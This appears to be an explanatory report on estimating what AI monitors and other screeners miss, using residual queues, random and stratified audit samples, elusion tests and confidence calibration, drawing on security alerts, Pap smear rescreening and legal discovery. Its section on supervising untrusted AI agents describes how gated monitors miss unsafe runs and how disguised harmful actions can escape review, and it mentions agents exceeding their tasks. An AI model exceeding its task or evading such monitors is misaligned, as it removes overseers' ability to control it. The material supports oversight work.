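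A company could save money by getting a second opinion only on the alerts where it matters most. *WARDEN* (Zane, 2026) describes a system in which a second agent challenges the first agent's verdict only if the alert is severe or the first agent's confidence is low. Zane tried it on 60 real alerts, and analysts were satisfied with 90% of the results, but that figure doesn't measure the miss rate. The second agent also doesn't check confident errors on alerts that don't look severe.

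In Tsegai and colleagues' test, the AI often closed an alert after its searches returned nothing, as if finding no records meant that nothing had happened. About 18% of the alerts dismissed this way were attacks, compared with roughly 9% of those dismissed after a successful search. A queue could also move up any dismissal that rests only on empty searches, whatever confidence the AI states.

A ranking does not show how much harm lies below the point where reviewers stop reading. *APHRODITE* describes an early alert classifier, ALAC, that dealt with this by also regularly sending analysts a few randomly chosen alerts.

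### Adding up weak signals

The best single rules in Uetz and colleagues' comparison judge each alert by counting what else happened on the same machine or address. Security teams call this risk-based alerting. Each alert adds to a running score for a user or machine, and the system notifies a person only when the score crosses a threshold. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic might each deserve dismissal, but together on one computer in one day they could mean that someone has broken in and is copying data out.

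Canale's system updates the risk score r with each new signal using the formula

r_new = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Here w is the weight of the signal, between 0 and 1. Three signals, each with a weight of 0.35, raise the score from 0 to 0.35, then to 0.58 and then to 0.73. The system raises an alert at 0.7 if at least two signals support it, so none of the three would have triggered an alert alone.

The weights matter more than the formula. Canale sets them with

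w = s / (1 + f/10)

where s is the signal's original score and f is how many times a day its rule fires. A score of 0.6 from a rule that fires twice a day gets a weight of 0.5. The same score from a rule that fires 50 times a day gets only 0.1. Within a limit of ten false alarms a day, this method found 49% of attacks. Combining the scores without the discount found 10%, and simply adding them up found 2%, because noisy rules filled the list.

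Combining signals across linked accounts and machines helped further. An attacker may steal a session on a laptop, use it to log in to a server and then read a database, leaving one weak signal in each place. When Canale's system passed part of each signal's weight to connected users and machines, it found 81% of the attacks that crossed several systems, compared with 62% without this step, using the same signals and the same limit on false alarms. The simulation recorded every system and every link between accounts, so the gain would probably be smaller at a real company.

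Uetz and colleagues got their best results by counting alerts both before and after the one they were ranking, which means waiting about half an hour to rank each alert. With earlier alerts only, the combined ranking's average fell from 0.92 to 0.75. That delay is a drawback for urgent alerts but hardly matters for a residual queue that people read once a shift.

### Suspicious, but not suspicious enough

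Research on supervising untrusted AI models also directs scarce human review to the most suspicious items. Weak signals can add up over an AI agent's run, meaning one attempt at a task. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a monitor that combines such signals. A set of rules that need little compute, called a gate, picks out actions worth checking. An AI auditor then reads each of these actions along with the steps before it and calls it benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the monitor flags the run, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

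On 149 recorded runs, 81 of them unsafe, auditing every action caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs. Auditing only the actions selected by a gate caught 72.8%, with fewer than a third as many audits. The full audit flagged ten unsafe runs that the gated version missed. In five of them, the gate skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few to flag the run.

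Showing people the runs with one or two suspicious verdicts could recover some of those five. It would not recover the five that the gate skipped, which need better rules or better records. Two of the skipped actions were clicks in a web browser, and the log recorded only the button's number, not its label.

Adding up suspicious verdicts worked better on the test runs than on a separate validation set. On the test runs, the three-verdict rule caught eight unsafe runs that no malicious verdict had flagged, with one false alarm. On the validation set, it caught two and raised five false alarms, because some harmless runs repeatedly looked suspicious. Five false alarms for two catches may be too many if each one shuts down an agent. If a person took a quick look at the flagged runs instead, finding two unsafe runs among seven would be excellent, although about half of all the runs in these tests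 were unsafe, a much higher share than in real use.

In 14 of the gated monitor's 59 detections, the only sign of trouble was that the auditing model's provider refused to process the record. Zhang and colleagues count these refusals as flags. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. It is reasonable to send a refused record to a human reviewer, but the reviewer gets no explanation with it.

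### Reopening old dismissals

A dismissal that is sensible when it is made may be wrong a month later. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that security teams seldom go back to check. They studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program or account and so in effect dismisses every similar alert in the future. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later.

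Some exclusions last because they are right. But exclusions on rules that offered the only protection against a technique lasted as long as the rest, so maintainers don't seem to review the riskiest ones first. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest this is because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing. They propose first reviewing exclusions that are broad and that any ordinary program could match, which would cut a list of 5,336 file path exclusions to 657.

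The reason to reopen a dismissal therefore has to come from outside the dismissed item, such as a warning about a compromised program, a new alert on the same account, or a change in the facts behind the verdict. Suppose the AI closed the 2 a.m. alert because the company's deployment tool had started the script. If the tool's maker later announces a break-in, the company should be able to find every alert the AI closed for that reason. That requires the monitor to have recorded the deciding fact in a searchable form.

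One wrong dismissal can also lead to others. Elastic's AI reads how analysts closed alerts from the same rule over the past 30 days, under instructions to treat the analysts' choice as the truth. This helps when the analysts were right, but each mistaken closure makes the next one more likely, so a team that reverses a dismissal should also look for later ones that relied on it.

### The 3CX alerts

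In March 2023, attackers whom security firms linked to North Korea put malicious code into the desktop app of 3CX, a maker of business phone software with more than 600,000 customers. On March 22, customers began asking on 3CX's forum about alerts from the antivirus product SentinelOne for behavior such as injecting code into other programs' memory. According to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*, customers were writing exceptions for the app because they trusted its maker. A 3CX support worker told them to contact SentinelOne themselves.

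According to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), 3CX's chief executive told The Register that the company had checked the app on VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines, and got the all clear. He added that such alerts were "not unusual for VoIP apps", meaning internet phone software. A second scan a few days later gave the same result. On March 29 the security firm CrowdStrike supplied full details, and several firms published warnings. 3CX disclosed the compromise the next day, according to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*.

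A residual queue would have added little, because customers and 3CX's support staff already had the alerts. They lacked a way to combine the reports. Each customer saw only its own alerts, while 3CX could see that complaints were accumulating. Risky Biz News argues that when four or five security vendors flag the same app, its maker should investigate.

The number of complaints alone would have been a poor guide. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute points out that in the same week, Microsoft's antivirus product wrongly flagged many links to Zoom, the video call service. A thousand customers of one antivirus product may all be reporting the same mistake. Alerts from different products are stronger evidence, so a queue should count distinct sources as well as reports.

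3CX's checks also failed to address the alert, because SentinelOne had flagged what the app did while running, whereas VirusTotal scanned the file. Repeating the scan added almost no evidence, much like the empty searches that misled AI triage. A customer on the forum suggested asking SentinelOne what it had detected, which would have been more informative. 3CX has since opened a forum section for antivirus alerts, where it says staff will escalate reports to the company whose product raised the alert.

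3CX could also have examined its own files. ReversingLabs, which sells tools for this kind of inspection, later found that two libraries in the app differed from the standard versions and that one had encrypted code attached. It argues that these signs should have been enough to pause the update. Pausing to compare the files would have been easy to reverse, and 3CX didn't need to be sure of an attack to justify it.

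MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* reports that the malware picked a date one to four weeks ahead and stayed inactive until then. A check of an infected computer after a few days could have found nothing wrong, so a dismissal made that week needed another look a month later. It is unclear how much harm the delay did. Zero Day reports that the attackers pursued only a small group of victims, including cryptocurrency firms, and that there was no evidence they had stolen any cryptocurrency.

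Once the attack was public, people could reinterpret old observations. The security firm Sophos gave customers a search that checked whether their computers had contacted the attackers' servers. ReversingLabs reports that Kaspersky, another security firm, had seen infections with a particular backdoor rise in March but connected them to 3CX only after the disclosure.

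## Random samples of dismissed items

Reviewers who work down a ranked queue read the dismissals most likely to be wrong, so their results are a poor guide to the rest. If analysts read the top 100 of 10,000 closed alerts and find 12 attacks, the full set might contain 12 attacks or 200. A random sample can narrow that range. Suppose a computer picks 500 of the 10,000 alerts at random, and five turn out to be attacks. Each sampled alert represents 20 of the total, so the best estimate is 100 attacks in all.

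This estimate doesn't rely on the monitor's ranking or its stated confidence. If the monitor dismissed 40 attacks as almost certainly benign, a queue ranked by suspicion would leave all 40 at the bottom. In the random sample, each has the same 1-in-20 chance of appearing as any other alert, so reviewers would see about two of them.

### Rereading one smear in ten

US rules require cervical screening laboratories to draw such samples. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that regulates laboratories, sets out the rule for its inspectors in *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix C* (2024). A supervisor or another experienced reader must re-examine at least 10% of the cases the first reader called negative. The laboratory picks these cases at random but must include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. It can't report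 results for the chosen cases until the second reader has finished.

First readers should not know which slides the laboratory will sample. If they knew, they could take extra care with those slides, and the sample would not measure their ordinary work. A company can protect its audit of an AI monitor in the same way by drawing the sample after the monitor has given its verdicts.

Adding high-risk patients to the sample helps the second reader find more missed disease, but it distorts the measured error rate. CDC advises that focused review can reveal problem areas, such as an employee who misses too much, but that only random rereading can measure a laboratory's false negative rate or compare it with another laboratory's. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists results from a state laboratory that reread three sets of its negative smears, counting borderline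 cells as abnormal.

| Negative smears reread | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Random sample from one year | 0.7% |
| All smears from high-risk patients in one year | 1.5% |
| Smears from the five years before a patient's high-grade or cancer diagnosis | 13.6% |

The laboratory looks almost 20 times worse in the last row than in the first. The women in the last row all went on to have a serious finding, so their earlier smears were much more likely to contain abnormal cells. Only the first row describes the laboratory's ordinary work, and it corresponds to a false negative rate of about 9% to 12%.

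Published false negative rates for cervical laboratories range from below 1% to 93%, according to the same appendix. Some studies reread only smears from high-risk patients, and others reported the false omission rate but called it the false negative rate. A company could make the first mistake with a residual queue. If 5% of the items at the top of the queue are harmful, the share among other dismissed items may be different.

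Laboratories also disagree about who counts as high-risk. In a survey described in *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (2025), 78.5% of laboratories included patients with an untreated abnormal smear in the previous year, and 67.3% included those with a recent abnormal biopsy. Two laboratories that follow the 10% rule could therefore report different error rates only because they reread smears from different kinds of patients.

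US laboratories must also do a purely focused review. When a patient's smear shows a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory rereads all the negative smears it still holds from that patient's past five years. This can correct the patient's record and teach the staff something. Similarly, a new warning about a compromised program gives a security team a reason to reopen old alerts.

### Machines that picked the smears

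In the 1990s two companies automated part of this work. CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides* reports that by December 1997 US regulators had approved the AutoPap 300 QC and PAPNET systems, but only for smears that people had already called negative. AutoPap scored each smear for how likely it was to be abnormal, and the laboratory reread roughly the top tenth, which was in effect a residual queue.

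Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, compared that queue with a random sample of the same size. They ran 14,914 smears through the machine at six centers and had staff reread all of them, so they could also count the missed abnormalities outside the queue. The top tenth contained 35% of all the missed abnormal smears and 52% of those showing at least a low-grade lesion. A random tenth would contain about 10% of each.

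AutoPap was clearly better than chance at finding missed disease. But 65% of the missed smears were outside its queue, where a laboratory using the machine routinely would never see them. The laboratory could estimate the total by dividing the number it found by 0.35, but only if the machine performed as well as it had in the trial. It could check this by reviewing a small random sample of the other 90% of smears. Patten worked for NeoPath, the machine's maker, which is another reason to check.

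According to the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, PAPNET instead scanned every negative smear and showed a technician enlarged images of the 128 cells or clusters most likely to be abnormal. Researchers tried it on earlier negative smears from women with high-grade abnormalities or cancer, and in about a third of the women it revealed abnormalities that people had missed.

O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues (1998), in *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears*, compared the machine with manual rereading of every smear, and their results were much less impressive. PAPNET found one more abnormal smear in every 913 cases, according to Relias Media's *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned*. At about $50 a slide, compared with $3 for manual rereading, each additional abnormal smear cost roughly $46,000 to find, and some of these showed only cells of uncertain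 significance. Staff had already reread the smears by hand, so PAPNET could add only abnormalities that two human readings had missed. A laboratory relying only on studies of women known to be ill would have expected it to find far more.

### What a clean sample can prove

Random samples are fair, but small ones reveal little about rare errors. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier called 980 smears negative, five of them wrongly. A 10% sample contains 98 smears, so it has about a 90% chance of missing any given one of the five. The chance that it misses all five is about 0.9⁵, or 59%.

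In that case the laboratory would estimate its false negative rate at zero, when the true rate is 20%. If the sample included one of the five, the laboratory would multiply by ten, estimate that it had missed ten smears, and put the rate at 33%. No possible result from this sample would give an estimate of 20%.

Combining samples over a longer period makes the estimate more precise. If the laboratory read 30,000 smears at the same error rates, it would reread 2,940 negatives and find about 15 mistakes. Even then, the 95% confidence interval (the range of false negative rates reasonably consistent with that result) would run from about 12% to 29%.

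Cervical screening can tolerate this imprecision partly because women are screened repeatedly. CDC calculates that a laboratory with a 25% miss rate would miss the same lesion in three annual smears only 1.6% of the time, if its errors were independent. If a monitor misses an agent deleting a production database, later checks can't prevent the deletion.

Suppose reviewers find no errors at all. If a share p of the dismissed items is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none of them is

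(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean reviews, the false omission rate could still be as high as 1%. To bound it at 1 in 10,000, reviewers need about 30,000 clean reviews, and the number is nearly the same whether the pile holds a million items or a billion.

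At two minutes each and $90 an hour, 30,000 reviews would take 1,000 hours and cost $90,000. Even if they found no harmful actions, the company couldn't rule out a false omission rate of 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example of a million agent actions, auto mode blocked 83 harmful actions and dismissed about 996,000 actions. At that rate, about 100 of the dismissed actions would be harmful, so the monitor would have missed more than half of all harmful actions.

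Random sampling is more practical for problems that happen often. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents went beyond their task in about one of every 12 or 13 sessions. If a monitor cleared half of the sessions where this happened, a random sample of 500 cleared sessions would contain about 20 of them, enough for a useful estimate. For the rarest and worst harms, a company would have to rely mainly on harmful examples that it plants itself.

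### Sampling some dismissals more heavily

A company can often get a better estimate from the same number of reviews by dividing the dismissed items into groups, called strata, and sampling each at its own rate. In an invented example, a monitor dismissed 100,000 items in a month, 5,000 of them with low confidence.

| | Doubtful | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed items | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Items reviewed | 1,000 | 950 |
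| Chance of selection | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
| Harmful items found | 20 | 1 |
| Estimated harmful items | 100 | 100 |

Each harmful item in the sample counts for as many items as it represents. This number, its weight, is one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated total = Σ 1/πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the chance of selecting item i, and the sum covers the harmful items that reviewers found. The 20 doubtful items count for 5 each and the confident one counts for 100, for a total of 200. A company that ignored the weights would apply the raw rate of 21 harmful items in 1,950 reviews to the whole pile and estimate nearly 1,100. The same correction would let a laboratory include extra high-risk patients in its sample and still get an unbiased estimate of its error rate, provided it knew each smear's chance of selection.

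The estimate is uncertain because the single harmful item in the confident group carries as much weight as the other 20 combined. If the sample had happened to miss it, the estimate would have been 100 instead of 200, and if reviewers had found a second one, it would have been 300.

If the company can afford another 2,000 reviews, it might be tempted to spend them on the doubtful group, where reviewers found harm 19 times as often. That would catch the most harm, but it would do little to improve the estimate. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, recommends dividing a second wave of audits by a rule from the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

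nₛ ∝ Nₛ × Sₛ

Here nₛ is the number of reviews in a group, Nₛ is the number of items in the group and Sₛ is how much the quantity being estimated varies within the group. For a count of harmful items, Sₛ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that is harmful. In the example, Nₛ × Sₛ is about 700 for the doubtful group and 3,080 for the confident group, so about 1,630 of the 2,000 new reviews should go to the confident group.

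The rule fails if the first wave finds no harm in a group, because Sₛ is then zero and the formula would assign no further reviews to the group whose error rate is least certain. Farahat avoids this by using the upper bound from the rule of three in place of zero. If all 950 confident dismissals had been harmless, the bound would be about 0.3%, and the confident group would receive 88% of the second wave.

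Afterwards, the company has to calculate each item's chance of selection across both waves, which is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂). A confident dismissal had a 1% chance in the first wave and a 1.7% chance in the second, or 2.7% combined. Each harmful item found in that group now counts for about 37 items instead of 100, so happening to draw one changes the estimate less.

Farahat developed this procedure for economists who use AI to label data, and tested it on 35,618 job postings that a language model had marked as remote or not. When the model flagged a job as remote, the posting's text supported that label about 95% of the time. But the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had listed as remote. Anyone who checked only the flagged postings would have concluded that the model worked very well.

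About 28,500 of the postings had no flag from the model and no keyword suggesting remote work. An early sample from this group contained no remote jobs, but it covered only about one posting in 300, and the share of remote jobs in the group could still have been as high as 3.3%. After Farahat's second wave, there were still no remote jobs among 336 sampled postings, which lowered the upper bound to 0.9%. At that rate, about 250 remote jobs could still have gone unnoticed.

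The audit also helped explain the misses. The text of about half the missed postings didn't include where the work took place. Many remote postings gave their location only as "United States", in a field the model hadn't seen. When Farahat added a rule that treated such postings as remote, the share of remote jobs found rose from 45% to 72%. Audits of an AI monitor's dismissals could reveal similar gaps, where one additional field would prevent many errors.

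### The documents nobody reads

Lawyers use random samples to check their own dismissals. In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the case, but it may have far too many documents for people to read. Lawyers use search terms or AI tools to pick out the documents likely to be relevant, then review those. Everything set aside is called the null set. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the null set to estimate what share of it is relevant. This share is called the elusion rate, and it is the same as the false omission rate.

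In the 2018 case *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the plaintiffs wanted to run such a test on a random sample of the null set. The defendants offered instead to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. The weakness of such a focused review is that people can't easily name a category of document they have never seen.

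A later dispute shows how easily people can misread an elusion test. In a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL over fans worn around the neck, a special master, who is a court-appointed official, ordered Deal Genius to run the test. According to a summary from the law firm Sidley, Deal Genius read 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones. O2COOL then asked for a targeted search of the null set, which returned 28 documents, all relevant. A second targeted search found 18 more.

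Two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 is an elusion rate of about 0.08%. The null set held about 660,000 documents, so the special master calculated that even this low rate left about 530 relevant ones. (The opinion, as FindLaw reproduces it, also mentions a null set of 590,706 documents, which would make the estimate just under 500.) With only two relevant documents in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

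The special master thought the sample might be unreliable because it contained none of the 28 documents that the targeted search found. That criticism seems too harsh. A random sample of 2,397 from 660,000 has a 0.36% chance of including any particular document, so it would miss all 28 about 90% of the time. The 46 documents from the two searches are also consistent with the estimate of 530. The sample had already indicated that hundreds of relevant documents were missing, though not which ones, and the targeted searches found some of them.

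His other, stronger criticism was that the null set contained too many irrelevant documents, which made relevant ones hard to capture in a sample. Adding 660,000 more newsletters to the null set would halve the elusion rate without recovering any missing documents. A company could likewise lower its monitor's false omission rate just by having it review more harmless activity.

To judge a search, lawyers therefore also need its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, give the standard definitions of both measures, from which it follows that

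recall = F / (F + e × D)

where F is the number of relevant documents found, e is the elusion rate and D is the number of documents set aside. If 530 relevant documents remained in the null set and Deal Genius had found 5,000, its recall would be about 90%. If it had found only 200, its recall would be about 27%, with exactly the same elusion rate. Farahat's data contain a real example. Among the postings where remote work was rarest, the model missed 44 of 60 remote jobs, or 73%, yet these made up only 1.2% of the postings it left unflagged.

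People who search for documents tend to overestimate the share of relevant ones they have found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched records about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results gave them little reason to suspect they had missed so many.

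Courts have not settled how much recall is enough. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) cites one court that required the parties to disclose their recall but declined to set a minimum. Another court provided a worksheet for estimating the number and importance of the missed documents. Reviewers of a monitor's dismissals could likewise record the severity of each error, since a few missed data leaks may matter more than 100 unwanted branch deletions.

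### Errors in reading the sample

All these calculations assume that reviewers recognize every harmful item in the sample, which they don't. Grossman and Cormack cite a study in which human reviewers identified between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents, with an average of 59%. If reviewers catch a share r of the harmful items they see, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × r)

If reviewers recognize 60% of harmful items (r = 60%), it takes 50,000 clean reviews to bound the false omission rate at 1 in 10,000, instead of the 30,000 needed if they recognized every one. If they did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, it would take about 220,000. A company can estimate r by mixing known harmful items into the sample.

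Reviewers' false alarms can make the estimate too high. Suppose reviewers wrongly call one harmless item in 1,000 harmful. In a random sample of 30,000 actions that the monitor flagged and then cleared, they would report about 30 harmless actions as harmful, compared with about four that really are harmful at the rate estimated earlier. The company therefore needs to confirm each apparent miss before counting it, for example by asking the developer.

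How closely reviewers look also affects what the sample measures. CDC tells laboratories to reread slides as they would in routine screening, because an exhaustive search would find abnormalities that no ordinary reader would catch. A normal review of a monitor's dismissed items estimates net misses, the errors a person would have caught. To estimate gross misses, reviewers would need to check more deeply, for example by running the command in a sealed copy of the workspace. Because this takes more work, a company could do it for a random part of the sample and use weights to combine the results.

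Hiding the monitor's verdict from reviewers may not be enough, because other information can sway them too. Farahat had a person decide which of 200 job postings were remote, first with the salary visible and then with it hidden. The relationship between pay and the person's decisions was about three times as steep when the salary was visible, although with so few postings the difference is only suggestive. Knowing that an agent belongs to a trusted team might sway someone auditing a monitor in the same way.

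An AI model can do much of the reading if people check it. In Farahat's audit, a language model read the postings first, and a person reviewed a random sample of those it had called on-site or uninformative. The person overturned none of the 38 decisions reviewed, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 8%. That rate is far too high for auditing a monitor whose own errors are much rarer. An AI reader may also miss the same problems as the monitor, so the company needs a much larger human check before it relies on the AI's counts.

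Repeated testing can make even a well-drawn sample misleading. Lewis and colleagues show this for document reviews that stop as soon as the recall estimated from a sample reaches its target. In their simplest example, every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. With a sample of ten documents, the review stops at about 45% recall on average, because it tends to stop when the sample overstates recall. A company makes a similar mistake if it keeps drawing new audit samples until one is clean, meaning it contains no harmful items. If samples contain one harmful item on average, each has about a 37% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one clean sample in three tries is about 75%. The company should fix the sample size and the pass mark in advance and report every result.

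The AI triage vendors discussed earlier use less formal checks. Smikar's regular review of dismissed alerts gives a full count only if analysts read every alert. At a large center, they would probably open only the ones that look odd. Elastic's accuracy figure can't reveal an attack that both the AI and the analysts dismissed. ALAC's random sampling of alerts came closer to a proper audit.

Random selection also makes evasion harder, because even a harmful action disguised as routine has some chance of being reviewed, though that chance may be small. If a company reviews one dismissal in 100, a single password theft has a 99% chance of escaping review. An agent that leaks data 100 times has only about a 37% chance of escaping review every time.

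## Confidence reports

Residual queues and random samples show people dismissed items. A confidence report instead gives people an estimate of how likely the dismissals are to be wrong, either individually or as a group.

A note on one dismissal might read "cleared, 3% chance of harm, because the user approved a similar action". The note helps a person decide whether to open that item, because it gives them the p in the decision rule and a reason they can check. A report on a whole batch gives the number of items the monitor cleared, its reasons, and an estimate of how many of them were harmful, with an interval. This report helps a manager decide whether to keep relying on the monitor, pay for more review, or stop the monitor from clearing some kinds of action.

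If the notes are calibrated, their probabilities add up to the expected number of harmful items, so 1,000 dismissals at 3% each should contain about 30. A company can compare that sum with the estimate from a random sample. If the sum is 30 and the estimate from the sample is 200, the notes are far too optimistic, even if each one looks reasonable.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If a monitor has to answer "allow" or "block", the probability it gives to "allow" can serve as its confidence. This requires no extra computation, but it works badly when the monitor reasons in writing first. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two models that screen content, one that reasons before its verdict and one that gives only a label. For the reasoning model,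 99.8% of the probabilities were at zero or one, probably because the reasoning had already settled the answer. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless content, that model kept about a tenth of its recall. The label-only model had smoother scores, so its threshold can be adjusted more easily. Auto mode's first stage, which answers with one word, may therefore give more usable probabilities than its second stage, which reasons first.

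A model can be asked to state its confidence as a number even if its maker hides the token probabilities, but the numbers cluster near the top of the scale. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model reported a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 on 91% of the questions in the main test. A rule that sends people only the cases below 50 would send them almost none, and at that cutoff the confidence reports of 24 of the 33 models failed the paper's validity check. At cutoffs between 90 and 95, the reports of 28 or 29 models passed.

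A company can also run the monitor several times on the same item and count how often it gives the same verdict. Ten runs take ten times the computing, and they reveal only errors that vary from run to run. If the monitor misreads the user's request the same way every time, its verdicts will all match. In a test by Li and colleagues, JEV, the judging model described earlier, gave the same verdict on all 96 repeated requests, but it changed four of 48 verdicts when they reworded the instructions. Varying the wording may therefore reveal more than repetition alone.

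A probe is a small separate model that uses the numbers a monitor computes internally while judging an item to predict whether the monitor's verdict is right. Training a probe requires access to those numbers and a set of verdicts already known to be right or wrong.

### Calibrated and useless

To measure calibration, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps and gives larger bins more weight:

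ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total, a_b is the share correct and c_b is the average confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the 800 verdicts it gave with 95% confidence, and on 60% of the 200 it gave with 70% confidence. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare sources of confidence in models that judge which of two answers is better. These are the results for one model, Llama 70B, on a hard set of questions and an easier one.

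| Source of confidence | ECE, hard set | ECE, easier set |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement across ten runs | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| Probe | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe did best on the hard set and worst on the easier one. According to Radharapu and colleagues, models are right so often on the easier set that their usual high confidence ratings look well calibrated. A monitor's dismissals are an extreme case of an easy set, since almost all of them are correct.

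Two monitors can both be well calibrated but differ in how much they help a reviewer find harmful items. Suppose a monitor clears 100,000 items, 100 of them harmful, and gives every item a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but a reviewer with time for 1,000 items would expect to find one harmful item, whichever 1,000 they picked. Another monitor, also calibrated, might give 5% to 1,000 of the items, 50 of which are harmful, and about 0.05% to the other 99,000, which contain the remaining 50. A reviewer who read the 1,000 items it rated most likely to be harmful would find 50 harmful ones.

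The ECE also stays small when tiny probabilities are wrong by a large factor, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. A monitor that put the chance of harm at zero for all 100,000 items would have an ECE of 0.001, far lower than any figure in the table. *TCE* (2023) describes a similar problem in real data where one class is very rare. Two standard measures gave small errors for several models, but none of them appeared well calibrated on the paper's own measure, which is based on statistical tests.

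Rewarding a monitor for low calibration error could make its reports less informative. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under previously known measures, a forecaster can get a lower error by always giving the base rate than by giving an honest probability for each case. A monitor trained on such a measure could learn to report 0.1% for every item, so its training score also has to reward distinguishing riskier items from safer ones.

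Comparing the expected and actual numbers of harmful items within each band of stated risk is more useful for choosing what to review. If the monitor gave 2,000 items a risk of about 2%, around 40 of them should be harmful. Reviewers can check a random sample from that band to estimate whether the number is closer to 40 or 400.

### Errors that a calibrated score hides

Even within a band, the average can be right while the errors follow an obvious pattern. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its confidence is calibrated, but anyone who looked at the type of question could predict the errors. Likewise, if all 100 harmful items in the example above were force-pushes, 0.1% would be the right average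 for the pile but much too low for a force-push.

A company might try to fix a monitor's confidence by recalibration, which replaces each stated figure with a corrected one. Dey and colleagues show how little this can do by splitting a score's average squared error into three parts:

squared error = noise + hidden information + scaling error

Noise is the part of the error that nobody could predict from the available facts. Hidden information is contained in those facts but not reflected in the score. Recalibration can reduce only the scaling error. If the model's confidence in the example had originally been 90%, its squared error would have been 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9², or 0.17. Correcting the 90% to 80% lowers this to 0.16. All of the remaining error comes from hidden information and would disappear if the system also considered whether a question involved converting time.

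Their experiments on small language models support this. For all four models, a predictor that used the model's internal activity had a lower error on a set of yes-or-no questions than a version that only adjusted the original score.

Better probabilities also don't guarantee better decisions about what to review. In one test, answers were accepted without review if their confidence was at least 0.9. Recalibration lowered the model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero. Dey and colleagues recommend checking that a corrected score is better on fresh labeled cases before adopting it, then testing whether the remaining errors are concentrated in cases that share some feature. To look for such patterns, a company could group its monitor's known misses by tool, team and how the user gave permission. It should also check how any new score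 changes the number of items people have to read.

### How well confidence tracks errors

Models' confidence is most informative when the evidence is in the text. In Li and colleagues' main tests, JEV was right on 55% of the items where its confidence was below 0.6 and on 98% of those where it was 1. They also had JEV and two GPT models judge whether general responses contained false claims, without a reference to check against. The three models were right only 54% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance, though their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. On that test, JEV's confidence was useless for telling its errors from its correct verdicts. A monitor may have the same problem when it must judge whether a user would have wanted an action and nothing in the session settles the question.

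Newer models still have this problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six AI companies on question answering, and 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. Only 15 had a stated confidence below 50. On Li and colleagues' two preference benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 53% and 68% of its errors, well above the shares for GPT-6 given earlier.

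*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and scored their stated probabilities. Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. A company therefore can't assume that upgrading its monitor will improve the monitor's confidence reports.

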